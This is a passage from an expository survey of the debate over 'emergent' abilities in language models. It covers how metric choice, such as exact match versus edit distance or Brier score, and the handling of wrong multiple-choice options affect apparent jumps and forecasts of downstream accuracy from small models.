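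## Arithmetic and the dispute over sudden abilities

As language models grow, they can get steadily better at predicting each digit of a sum and still get nearly every whole sum wrong until they are quite large. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many apparently sudden abilities come from this effect and how many reflect a real change in the model. Current models do such sums easily, but the argument still matters for using small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do.

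### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Much of the paper's evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests.

Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases of a seemingly sudden ability. The models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, after seeing two solved examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion. Among GPT-3 models, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers. Results were similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.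 Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection, warning that exact match on long answers might make many small improvements look like one sudden one. They also computed the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump. On all six, the loss fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They still thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

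### How steady progress can look like a jump

A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that the metric was the main explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with $N$ parameters, they assume a loss per token of

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

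where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. Since loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, the probability of the correct token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has $L$ tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

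With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 moves exact match from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

The table shows an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | $p$ | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 3.99 |
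| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.75 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 13.5% | 1.65 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 36.8% | 0.91 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 60.7% | 0.48 |

The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right. On a test with 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero, so a researcher might conclude that it can't add at all. Schaeffer and colleagues consider small test sets the second main cause of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric.

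In this model, $p^L$ is also the likelihood of the whole answer, so the likelihood rises as abruptly as exact match. Switching from accuracy to likelihood therefore does not by itself remove the jump. The curve straightens only if one takes the logarithm of the likelihood, which gives $-L$ times the loss per token, or scores the tokens separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the answer's tokens separately, using the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer is 8142, the model writes 8152 and each digit is a token, the distance is 1. The expected distance is about $L(1-p)$, or slightly more if the model sometimes writes too many or too few tokens.

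### What the tests showed

Although the argument starts from loss, only one of the three tests on language models rescored them with their probabilities.

The arithmetic test used only written answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump, while edit distance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

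Four models aren't many for judging whether a curve is smooth. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, and the 13-billion-parameter model at which Wei and colleagues saw the jump on three-digit sums falls between them. The larger test set is better evidence because it shows directly that the small models could do some of the sums.

The next test was a count of published cases. BIG-Bench tasks use 39 preferred metrics, and in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four of them. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That sounds damning, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't report what share of all the tasks used those two metrics. If most of them did, most emergent abilities would appear there whatever the cause. (They also warn that some jumps may be chance, given the number of combinations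 of task, metric and model family. They put this at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to 88,000.)

The formula $p^L$ doesn't explain sudden jumps in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice per question. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to all-or-nothing scoring of each question. But test accuracy is an average over many questions, so it would still rise gradually if the correct option became the most likely one at a different model size on each question. For accuracy to rise sharply, this has to happen at about the same size on many questions, and the scoring alone doesn't explain why it would.

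Schaeffer and colleagues did use probabilities in their test of LaMDA. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which depends on the probability of every option, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. When they scored a small network for recognising handwritten digits image by image, it improved steadily as it grew. When they gave credit only for getting every image in a set right, it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced the jumps in language models. They wrote that they weren't claiming that emergent abilities are impossible in language models. In a figure caption in the preprint, they wrote that the researcher's choice of metrics creates emergent abilities, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference,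 they wrote only that the choice can explain them.

### Where the power law holds

The formula describes a model that samples its answers at a temperature of 1. For any one question, such a model's chance of an exact match is the likelihood of the correct answer, whether or not its errors are independent. The formula is approximate because it replaces all the token probabilities with a single $p$.

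Suppose a model gives every correct digit a probability of 0.9 on half the sums and 0.4 on the other half, perhaps because the harder half involve carrying. The mean loss per token corresponds to a $p$ of 0.6, so the formula predicts an accuracy of $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. The model's actual accuracy under sampling is the average of $0.9^5$ and $0.4^5$, which is 30%. The formula underestimates how often the model is exactly right whenever the total loss differs from question to question.

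Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that an evaluator can therefore check for an exact match without generating any text, by testing whether every correct token is the model's top choice. A model that gives each of five correct tokens a probability of 0.6 gets the answer right every time under greedy decoding, compared with 7.8% of the time under sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the most probable word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, sampling reproduces the greedy text over $T$ steps with probability $0.45^T$. For ten steps, that is about one time in 3,000.

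Under greedy decoding, what matters is whether the correct token beats its strongest rival. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) works out the chance of this in a simplified case where all the remaining probability belongs to one rival and random noise disturbs both log-probabilities. The chance that the correct token wins is then

$$f(p) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

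where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and independent noise, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 takes exact match on five tokens from 3% to 54% to over 99%. Under sampling it goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so greedy decoding can make the rise a good deal steeper.

Under greedy decoding, exact-match accuracy can still fall geometrically with answer length, but the ratio is then the top-one accuracy per token. The scaling law for loss doesn't guarantee that top-one accuracy rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation depends on sampling, but they ran their arithmetic test at a temperature of 0 as well as 1 and report smooth progress in edit distance, so their finding doesn't depend on it.

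They also acknowledge that errors aren't really independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, examined this with longer tasks. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of making no mistake is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

That is about 69 steps when $p$ is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999, so raising the accuracy of each step by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers gave them a list of words, each with a number, then named one word after another and asked the models to keep a running total of the numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

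The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. This affected larger models too, but not models that reasoned at length before answering. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that failures on long tasks cluster at a particular stage.

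A single wrong token makes an answer fail exact match. Any later errors it causes don't change that score, but they do increase the edit distance. Two models with the same edit distance can therefore have quite different exact-match scores, depending on whether their errors are spread over many answers or concentrated in a few.

### Whether partial credit means anything

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees no use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Token edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally close to 38.

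For a user who needs correct sums, this seems right. A model that goes from 3% to 59% exact match has become much more useful, even if its per-digit accuracy improved smoothly. But the 2022 claim was also that nobody could have predicted the change, and a metric can be valuable for prediction even if no user cares about it. Jason Wei agrees, provided that the smoother metric predicts exact match. When he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team's loss measurements had improved early, but the team couldn't use them to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

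He also points out that smoother metrics don't always remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss bends sharply at about the model size where the ordinary score jumps. Wei and colleagues also found jumps under several metrics that give partial credit for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words or phrases. These jumps are weaker evidence than the bend in the loss, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a simulation that one version of ROUGE falls steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

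### Loss can improve while knowledge doesn't

The likelihood a model gives the correct answer can rise smoothly without the model getting better at choosing that answer. Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probability of the correct and incorrect options on three multiple-choice tasks. Both rose together as the models grew, until they diverged at a certain size, where accuracy improved substantially.

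The average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options can both rise, even though the probabilities of the options sum to one. Suppose a small model does no better than chance on a set of two-option questions and puts a probability of 0.99 on one option at random. Half the time that is the correct option, so the average log-probability is −2.31 for both the correct and the incorrect options. A larger model that also does no better than chance, but gives each option 0.5, has an average of −0.69 for both. Its loss is less than a third of the smaller model's, although both models get half the questions right. Wei and colleagues give this explanation, noting that larger models produced less extreme probabilities.

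The Brier score has the same weakness. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a four-option test on which each letter is equally often correct. A model that always puts all its probability on A has a mean Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither uses the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

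They applied the same standard to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves. The four tasks had two, two, four and five options. Assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, random guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If the assumption is right, the smaller models were merely becoming less overconfident, and the one test in the 2023 paper that rescored models with their probabilities gives little support to its conclusion. (A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and others also found that the Brier score tracks training compute less closely than the choice-normalised probability of the correct option does.)

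Du and colleagues then trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, because a small model with a lot of training can match a larger one with less. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size.

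On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. For the two exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

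This is the most direct answer to the claim that continuous metrics make jumps disappear, at least for exams. It is weaker evidence about arithmetic, because Du and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for the word problems. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, since loss depends on the vocabulary and the training text. They found a bend in a curve, followed by a gradual rise, which is less dramatic than the word "emergence" suggests.

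Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a reason why scores might stay flat for so long. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. For each question they took the choice-normalised probability of the correct option, $p_c$, and computed

$$-(1-p_c)^2$$

so that higher is better and the split among the wrong options doesn't matter. As models grew, scores on easy questions first rose, then fell, then rose again. On hard questions they first fell and then rose. Below the threshold, the decline on one group roughly cancelled the improvement on the other, so the total hardly moved. It took off at about the size where the easy questions began improving again.

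One of the hard MMLU questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave it an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

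Averaging over all questions can hide changes even when the metric is continuous. With the new score, performance improved smoothly on a test of questions in Persian but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. The arithmetic questions were multiple choice, so all-or-nothing scoring of written digits can't explain the sharp rise on that test.

Wu and Lo also tried to make the prediction that Jason Wei had said was missing. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On three datasets, this predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve did. But they had located each threshold by eye, from data that included the larger models, so they already knew where the rise began. They had also sorted the questions using the small models' results. A question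 on which those models favoured the right letter by chance would count as easy, and some of the later decline on such questions may just be the loss of that chance advantage.

### Training the same model many times

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits.

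At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, apart from one abrupt step when the models gained a third layer. A researcher with one run per size could easily see a jump because a run failed at one size and the run at the next size succeeded. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones score zero, and that 10%, 40% and 80% of runs succeed at three sizes. The average score rises from 9% to 36% to 72%, but one run at each size might give scores of 0%, 0% and 90%.

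Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups by replacing it with a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over all the answers. The two groups remained. The highest loss is a sensible substitute for exact match, because one badly predicted digit spoils a sum even if the average loss is low. But it reflects only the worst token in each answer, so this result alone doesn't show that the average loss also splits into two groups.

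Their experiment with MMLU does show a split in ordinary loss. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on MMLU also fell into separate groups, while the loss on the training text as a whole formed a single smooth hump. With only 5% MMLU questions in the mix, nearly all the runs had an accuracy close to zero, but their MMLU losses still fell into separate groups.

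The jumps in individual models were real, but the chance of a jump changed more gradually than it appeared from any one run. The evidence comes from very small models and one partly retrained model, because training a frontier model 200 times would be too expensive.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. The researchers used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 saved copies from each training run. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The researchers dated the ability to the first saved copy in which the correct token was the model's top choice, which is top-one accuracy on a single example. The token's probability stayed very small until that point, then rose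 sharply between one saved copy and the next.

The timing varied with the seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. When the team copied the new attention patterns of 16 attention heads into the model saved just before the jump, that model gained most of the ability.

This is good evidence for an abrupt change during training, though a jump over time is different from a jump between finished models of different sizes. The correct token's probability can also remain very small while the model improves a lot. If it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls by 6.9, but the token is still far from ranking first. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures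 during training, but these measures describe the vocabulary and word lengths of the text a model produces, so they provide little evidence about whether it can answer a question.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. A second experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests how real jumps could coexist with smooth scaling laws. They trained a one-layer Transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model learned which input bits one of the outputs depended on. A large language model learns a huge number of such patterns at different times, so its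 average loss could fall smoothly even if it learned each one abruptly. A smooth average would then be poor evidence that progress on any particular task is smooth, an assumption Schaeffer and colleagues made when they derived $p^L$.

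## Multiple-choice tests: from likelihood to accuracy

A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer as they do in addition. Accuracy on these tests is still much harder to predict from a model's training than the likelihood of the correct answer is. The main reason is that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change as models grow.

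### From log-likelihood to score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step. Three of them had argued in the 2023 paper that abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of metric.

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, computed over the whole vocabulary. Raising $e$ to that power gives the option's probability, and dividing this by the sum of the probabilities of all the listed options gives its choice-normalised probability, $p_{\text{choices}}$. The Brier score and accuracy both depend only on the options' normalised probabilities.

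The researchers examined how closely the result of each step follows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimated compute as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. They used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) with up to 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions).

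For each question and each model family, they calculated the correlation between the models' compute and their scores, using three standard measures. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only how the models rank by compute and by score.

On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with log-likelihood as the score, in every model family studied. Converting log-likelihoods into probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so it can't change the Spearman and Kendall correlations. Normalising the probabilities over the answer options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to only about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

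The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Log-likelihood followed compute most closely, then came the probability over the vocabulary, the choice-normalised probability, the Brier score and accuracy. To test this ordering, Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and checked every combination of benchmark, model family and summary. The ordering held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's measure, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's. (They write that they checked only strict inequalities. Log-likelihood and probability always tie under Spearman's and Kendall's measures, so the count can't have included that pair.)

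Part of the drop in correlation for accuracy comes from the metric itself, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that, of eight models, only the one trained with the most compute answers a question correctly. Accuracy never falls as compute increases, but the Spearman correlation between the two is only 0.58. The fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence because the probabilities are continuous both before and after normalising.

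### Wrong options as rivals

The correct option's normalised probability depends on the likelihood of every option, so it can fall even as the correct option's own likelihood rises. For example, if a larger model gives more probability to both options of a two-option question, the correct option's normalised probability falls when the wrong option's probability grows by a larger factor.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
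|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability of its rival | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Choice-normalised probability | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The likelihood of the correct option triples, but the answer goes from right to wrong. Knowing how the correct option's likelihood changes with compute is not enough, alone, to predict this.

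The probabilities of the correct and wrong options can rise together because wrong options are usually plausible phrases on the right subject, and better models give more probability to text of that kind. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on several benchmarks, both tended to rise as compute increased. If they always rose in proportion, each option's share of their total probability would stay the same, and accuracy would be easy to predict. But among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

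Even the correct option's share doesn't always determine whether the model answers correctly when that share is below 0.5. With four options, a share of 0.4 gives a correct answer if the other three have 0.2 each, but a wrong one if one of them has 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues write that we can tell little about accuracy from a share below 0.5. This is slightly too strong, because with four options a share below 0.25 always means a wrong answer, but the share will still be between 0.25 and 0.5 on many hard questions.

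They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is about as probable as the correct option, and we can't tell how often that happens from an average over many questions. A good forecast might therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. They think this may be possible but leave it to others.

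Benchmark accuracy may be predictable even if accuracy on single questions isn't. If three models of increasing size had a 40%, 50% and 60% chance of getting any given question right on a 1,000-question test, many questions would flip between right and wrong as the models got larger, and scores on single questions would correlate poorly with compute. The overall scores would still usually land within about three points of 40%, 50% and 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues already had the results for all their models and didn't try to predict the larger ones from the smaller ones, so their study explains why prediction is difficult but doesn't measure how inaccurate forecasts are.

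### Why the Brier score doesn't restore predictability

The Brier score has no threshold at which a tiny change in probability turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the example with a share of 0.4, it is 0.48 if the wrong options split the rest evenly and 0.72 if one rival has it all. That is a milder change than accuracy's fall from 1 to 0, but it comes from the same source. The Brier score uses the normalised probabilities, so it can't undo what normalising did. With only two options it equals

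$$2\,(1 - p_{\text{choices}})^2$$

which puts models in exactly the same order as the normalised probability does.

In the 2023 paper, the Brier score made the sudden jumps in LaMDA's accuracy disappear. That result was about the shape of an average, which had no jumps because a small change in probabilities causes only a small change in the Brier score. The 2024 result is about how closely the score on each question follows compute. The two results are compatible, since a curve without jumps can still bend in an unexpected direction. But the later result weakens the hope that a continuous metric would be enough to make multiple-choice performance predictable.

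### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Developers want to predict a large model's score before paying to train it. The usual method predicts likelihood first and then accuracy. Researchers train small models, fit a curve relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, and extend it to the planned model's compute. They then convert the predicted loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from chance accuracy at high loss to nearly perfect accuracy at low loss.

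Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of this kind for ARC Challenge. The small models used at most $10^{22}$ operations, while the planned model, with 405 billion parameters, used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, about 3,800 times as many. The forecast was only slightly too low. But ARC Challenge is the only benchmark for which the report shows a forecast. Meta also fitted the sigmoid partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones, so only the loss curve had to be extrapolated over the full 3,800-fold increase.

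In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the performance of two much larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of text. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

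For each benchmark, they fitted the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where the loss falls towards a floor $E$ as the model and its training text grow. They converted it to accuracy with

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

For MMLU, the fitted values were $a = -0.74$, $b = 1.00$, $k = 4.83$ and $L_0 = 0.62$. With these values, the predicted accuracy is 30% at a loss of 1.2 bits per byte, 41% at 0.9 and 56% at 0.7. At very high losses the curve flattens at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

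The forecasts were within about two points of the true accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The largest errors, 10 and 11 points, were on ARC Challenge, which Meta had predicted well. That benchmark has 1,172 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen would normally account for only about three points.

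The errors from the two steps can add up. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was off by 7.0%, and the sigmoid was off by 7.6% even when the researchers gave it the model's true loss. Together, the two steps missed the accuracy by 16.9%. The errors can also offset each other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the team left out of the main eight because it was too noisy, the two steps had errors of 11.4% and 4.3%, but the combined error was 1.8%.

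To account for the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the loss on the correct answer with the cross-entropy over the options, which is minus the logarithm of the correct option's normalised share. The true value of this cross-entropy predicted accuracy better than the true loss did, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But the complete forecasts became less accurate. Their average error over the eight benchmarks rose to about 5 points for both targets, and on MMLU the error for the smaller target rose from 0.6 points to 9.0.

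However, small errors in the new quantity led to large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics, a cross-entropy of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. The range is probably this narrow because the scores are losses per byte, which differ little between options. If two options have losses of 0.90 and 0.98, their shares are 0.52 and 0.48, and the cross-entropy is 0.65 even though the model chooses correctly. The loss on the correct answer is easier to predict, but it doesn't account for the incorrect options, and the measure that does must be predicted very precisely.

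Oddly, the loss on ordinary web text did better on average than either. Its mean error across the eight benchmarks, calculated from the published errors, was about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on the correct answer, because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because the loss on web text may be a poor predictor of performance on tasks in other fields.

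All these forecasts were for tests in which the evaluator scores the text of each option. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Small models only guess in that format, so their results can't be used to fit the sigmoid. Both large models stayed at the level of guessing early in training, then their accuracy rose sharply on all the benchmarks at about the same point. That suggests they were learning how to answer with a letter, rather than learning eight subjects at once. To predict the final MMLU score in this format, the researchers had to use copies saved during the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the other's. The errors were below half a point, but a forecast that needs half the training run saves much less money.

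### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

A team at Apple thinks the detour through loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Calling the result $Q$ and the training compute $C$, they fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

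The curve can be S-shaped even though it has only two adjustable numbers. For instance, if $-\ln Q$ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, $Q$ might go from 0.06 to 0.25, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84.

They fitted the curve to models trained with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct fit had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.35% and 6.67% for two versions of the two-step method. They describe these as averages over all twelve of their benchmarks, but the 1.96% matches their detailed results only as an average over five of the multiple-choice tests. Over all twelve, which include mathematics and programming, the direct fit's error was 4.72%.

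Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and training text, the average error exceeded 30 points. They fitted a formula with seven adjustable numbers to only 16 models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two numbers to dozens of models, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller of Bhagia's target models was trained on about 570. The two groups also extrapolated over very different distances, as the table shows.

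| Forecast | Method | Target's compute relative to the largest small model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Two steps | about 3,800 times | slightly too low, one benchmark |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Two steps | about 80 times | 3.8 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Two steps | about 200 times | 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Two steps | up to 6.7 times | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
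| Krajewski and colleagues | Direct | up to 6.7 times | 1.5 points |

Only the last two rows give a fair comparison of the methods, since they use the same models and benchmarks. In them, the direct fit does better over a short extrapolation. None of these studies tested the direct fit over an extrapolation as long as Meta's.

Krajewski and colleagues also found that log-probability, loss and the Brier score all predicted accuracy well, with a sigmoid explaining more than 95% of the variation in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found weak correlations. But Krajewski and colleagues averaged each metric over a whole benchmark, and their models all shared one design and one mixture of training text. Under those conditions, the probabilities of the wrong answers seem to change regularly enough for a curve to account for them. They warn that their curves depend on the training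 mixture and hold only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because including them made the fits worse.

### How often the curves fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for such regularity in published results for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and others. They examined how performance changed as the models' loss on general text fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge.

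Details of the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The first study used fewer answer options, which changes the set of wrong answers the correct one is compared with but not the correct answer's likelihood. Other details differed too, so the number of options may not be the cause. On BoolQ, performance showed no trend in one study, apparently because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

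The 39% is not a failure rate for the forecasts above, because Lourie and colleagues started from the loss on general text, whereas Meta used the loss on the correct answers and Apple's direct fit used no loss at all. Their figure is a reason to check a curve on each new task before relying on it. Similarly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature as a whole that choosing a metric carefully makes benchmark results more regular but doesn't remove all the irregularity.

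A newer approach uses more of the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary than just the likelihood of the correct answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and recorded how well the model predicted each token. They combined ten measures, including loss and top-one accuracy, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. During training, measures of this kind predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

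Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult tests such as GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' test scores. The best single measure, chosen on some of the tests and then tried on others, reached 0.54. The measure chosen most often was top-one accuracy on expert solutions, with extra weight on rare tokens. Loss on the same solutions was also a candidate, so top-one accuracy did better than likelihood on identical text in this case. A weighted combination of all 80 measures reached 0.81, but that figure is slightly inflated because the combination was fitted partly to the same models' scores on other tests.

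### When the two metrics give opposite advice

The choice of metric can also reverse the answer to a practical question, such as whether retrieval helps small models more than large ones. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adding them to the model's prompt.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model five retrieved passages per question, from collections of up to 20 billion tokens. They measured the benefit by the perplexity of the correct answer, by the Brier score over the options, and by the share of questions the model got wrong. In each case they fitted the gain from retrieval as

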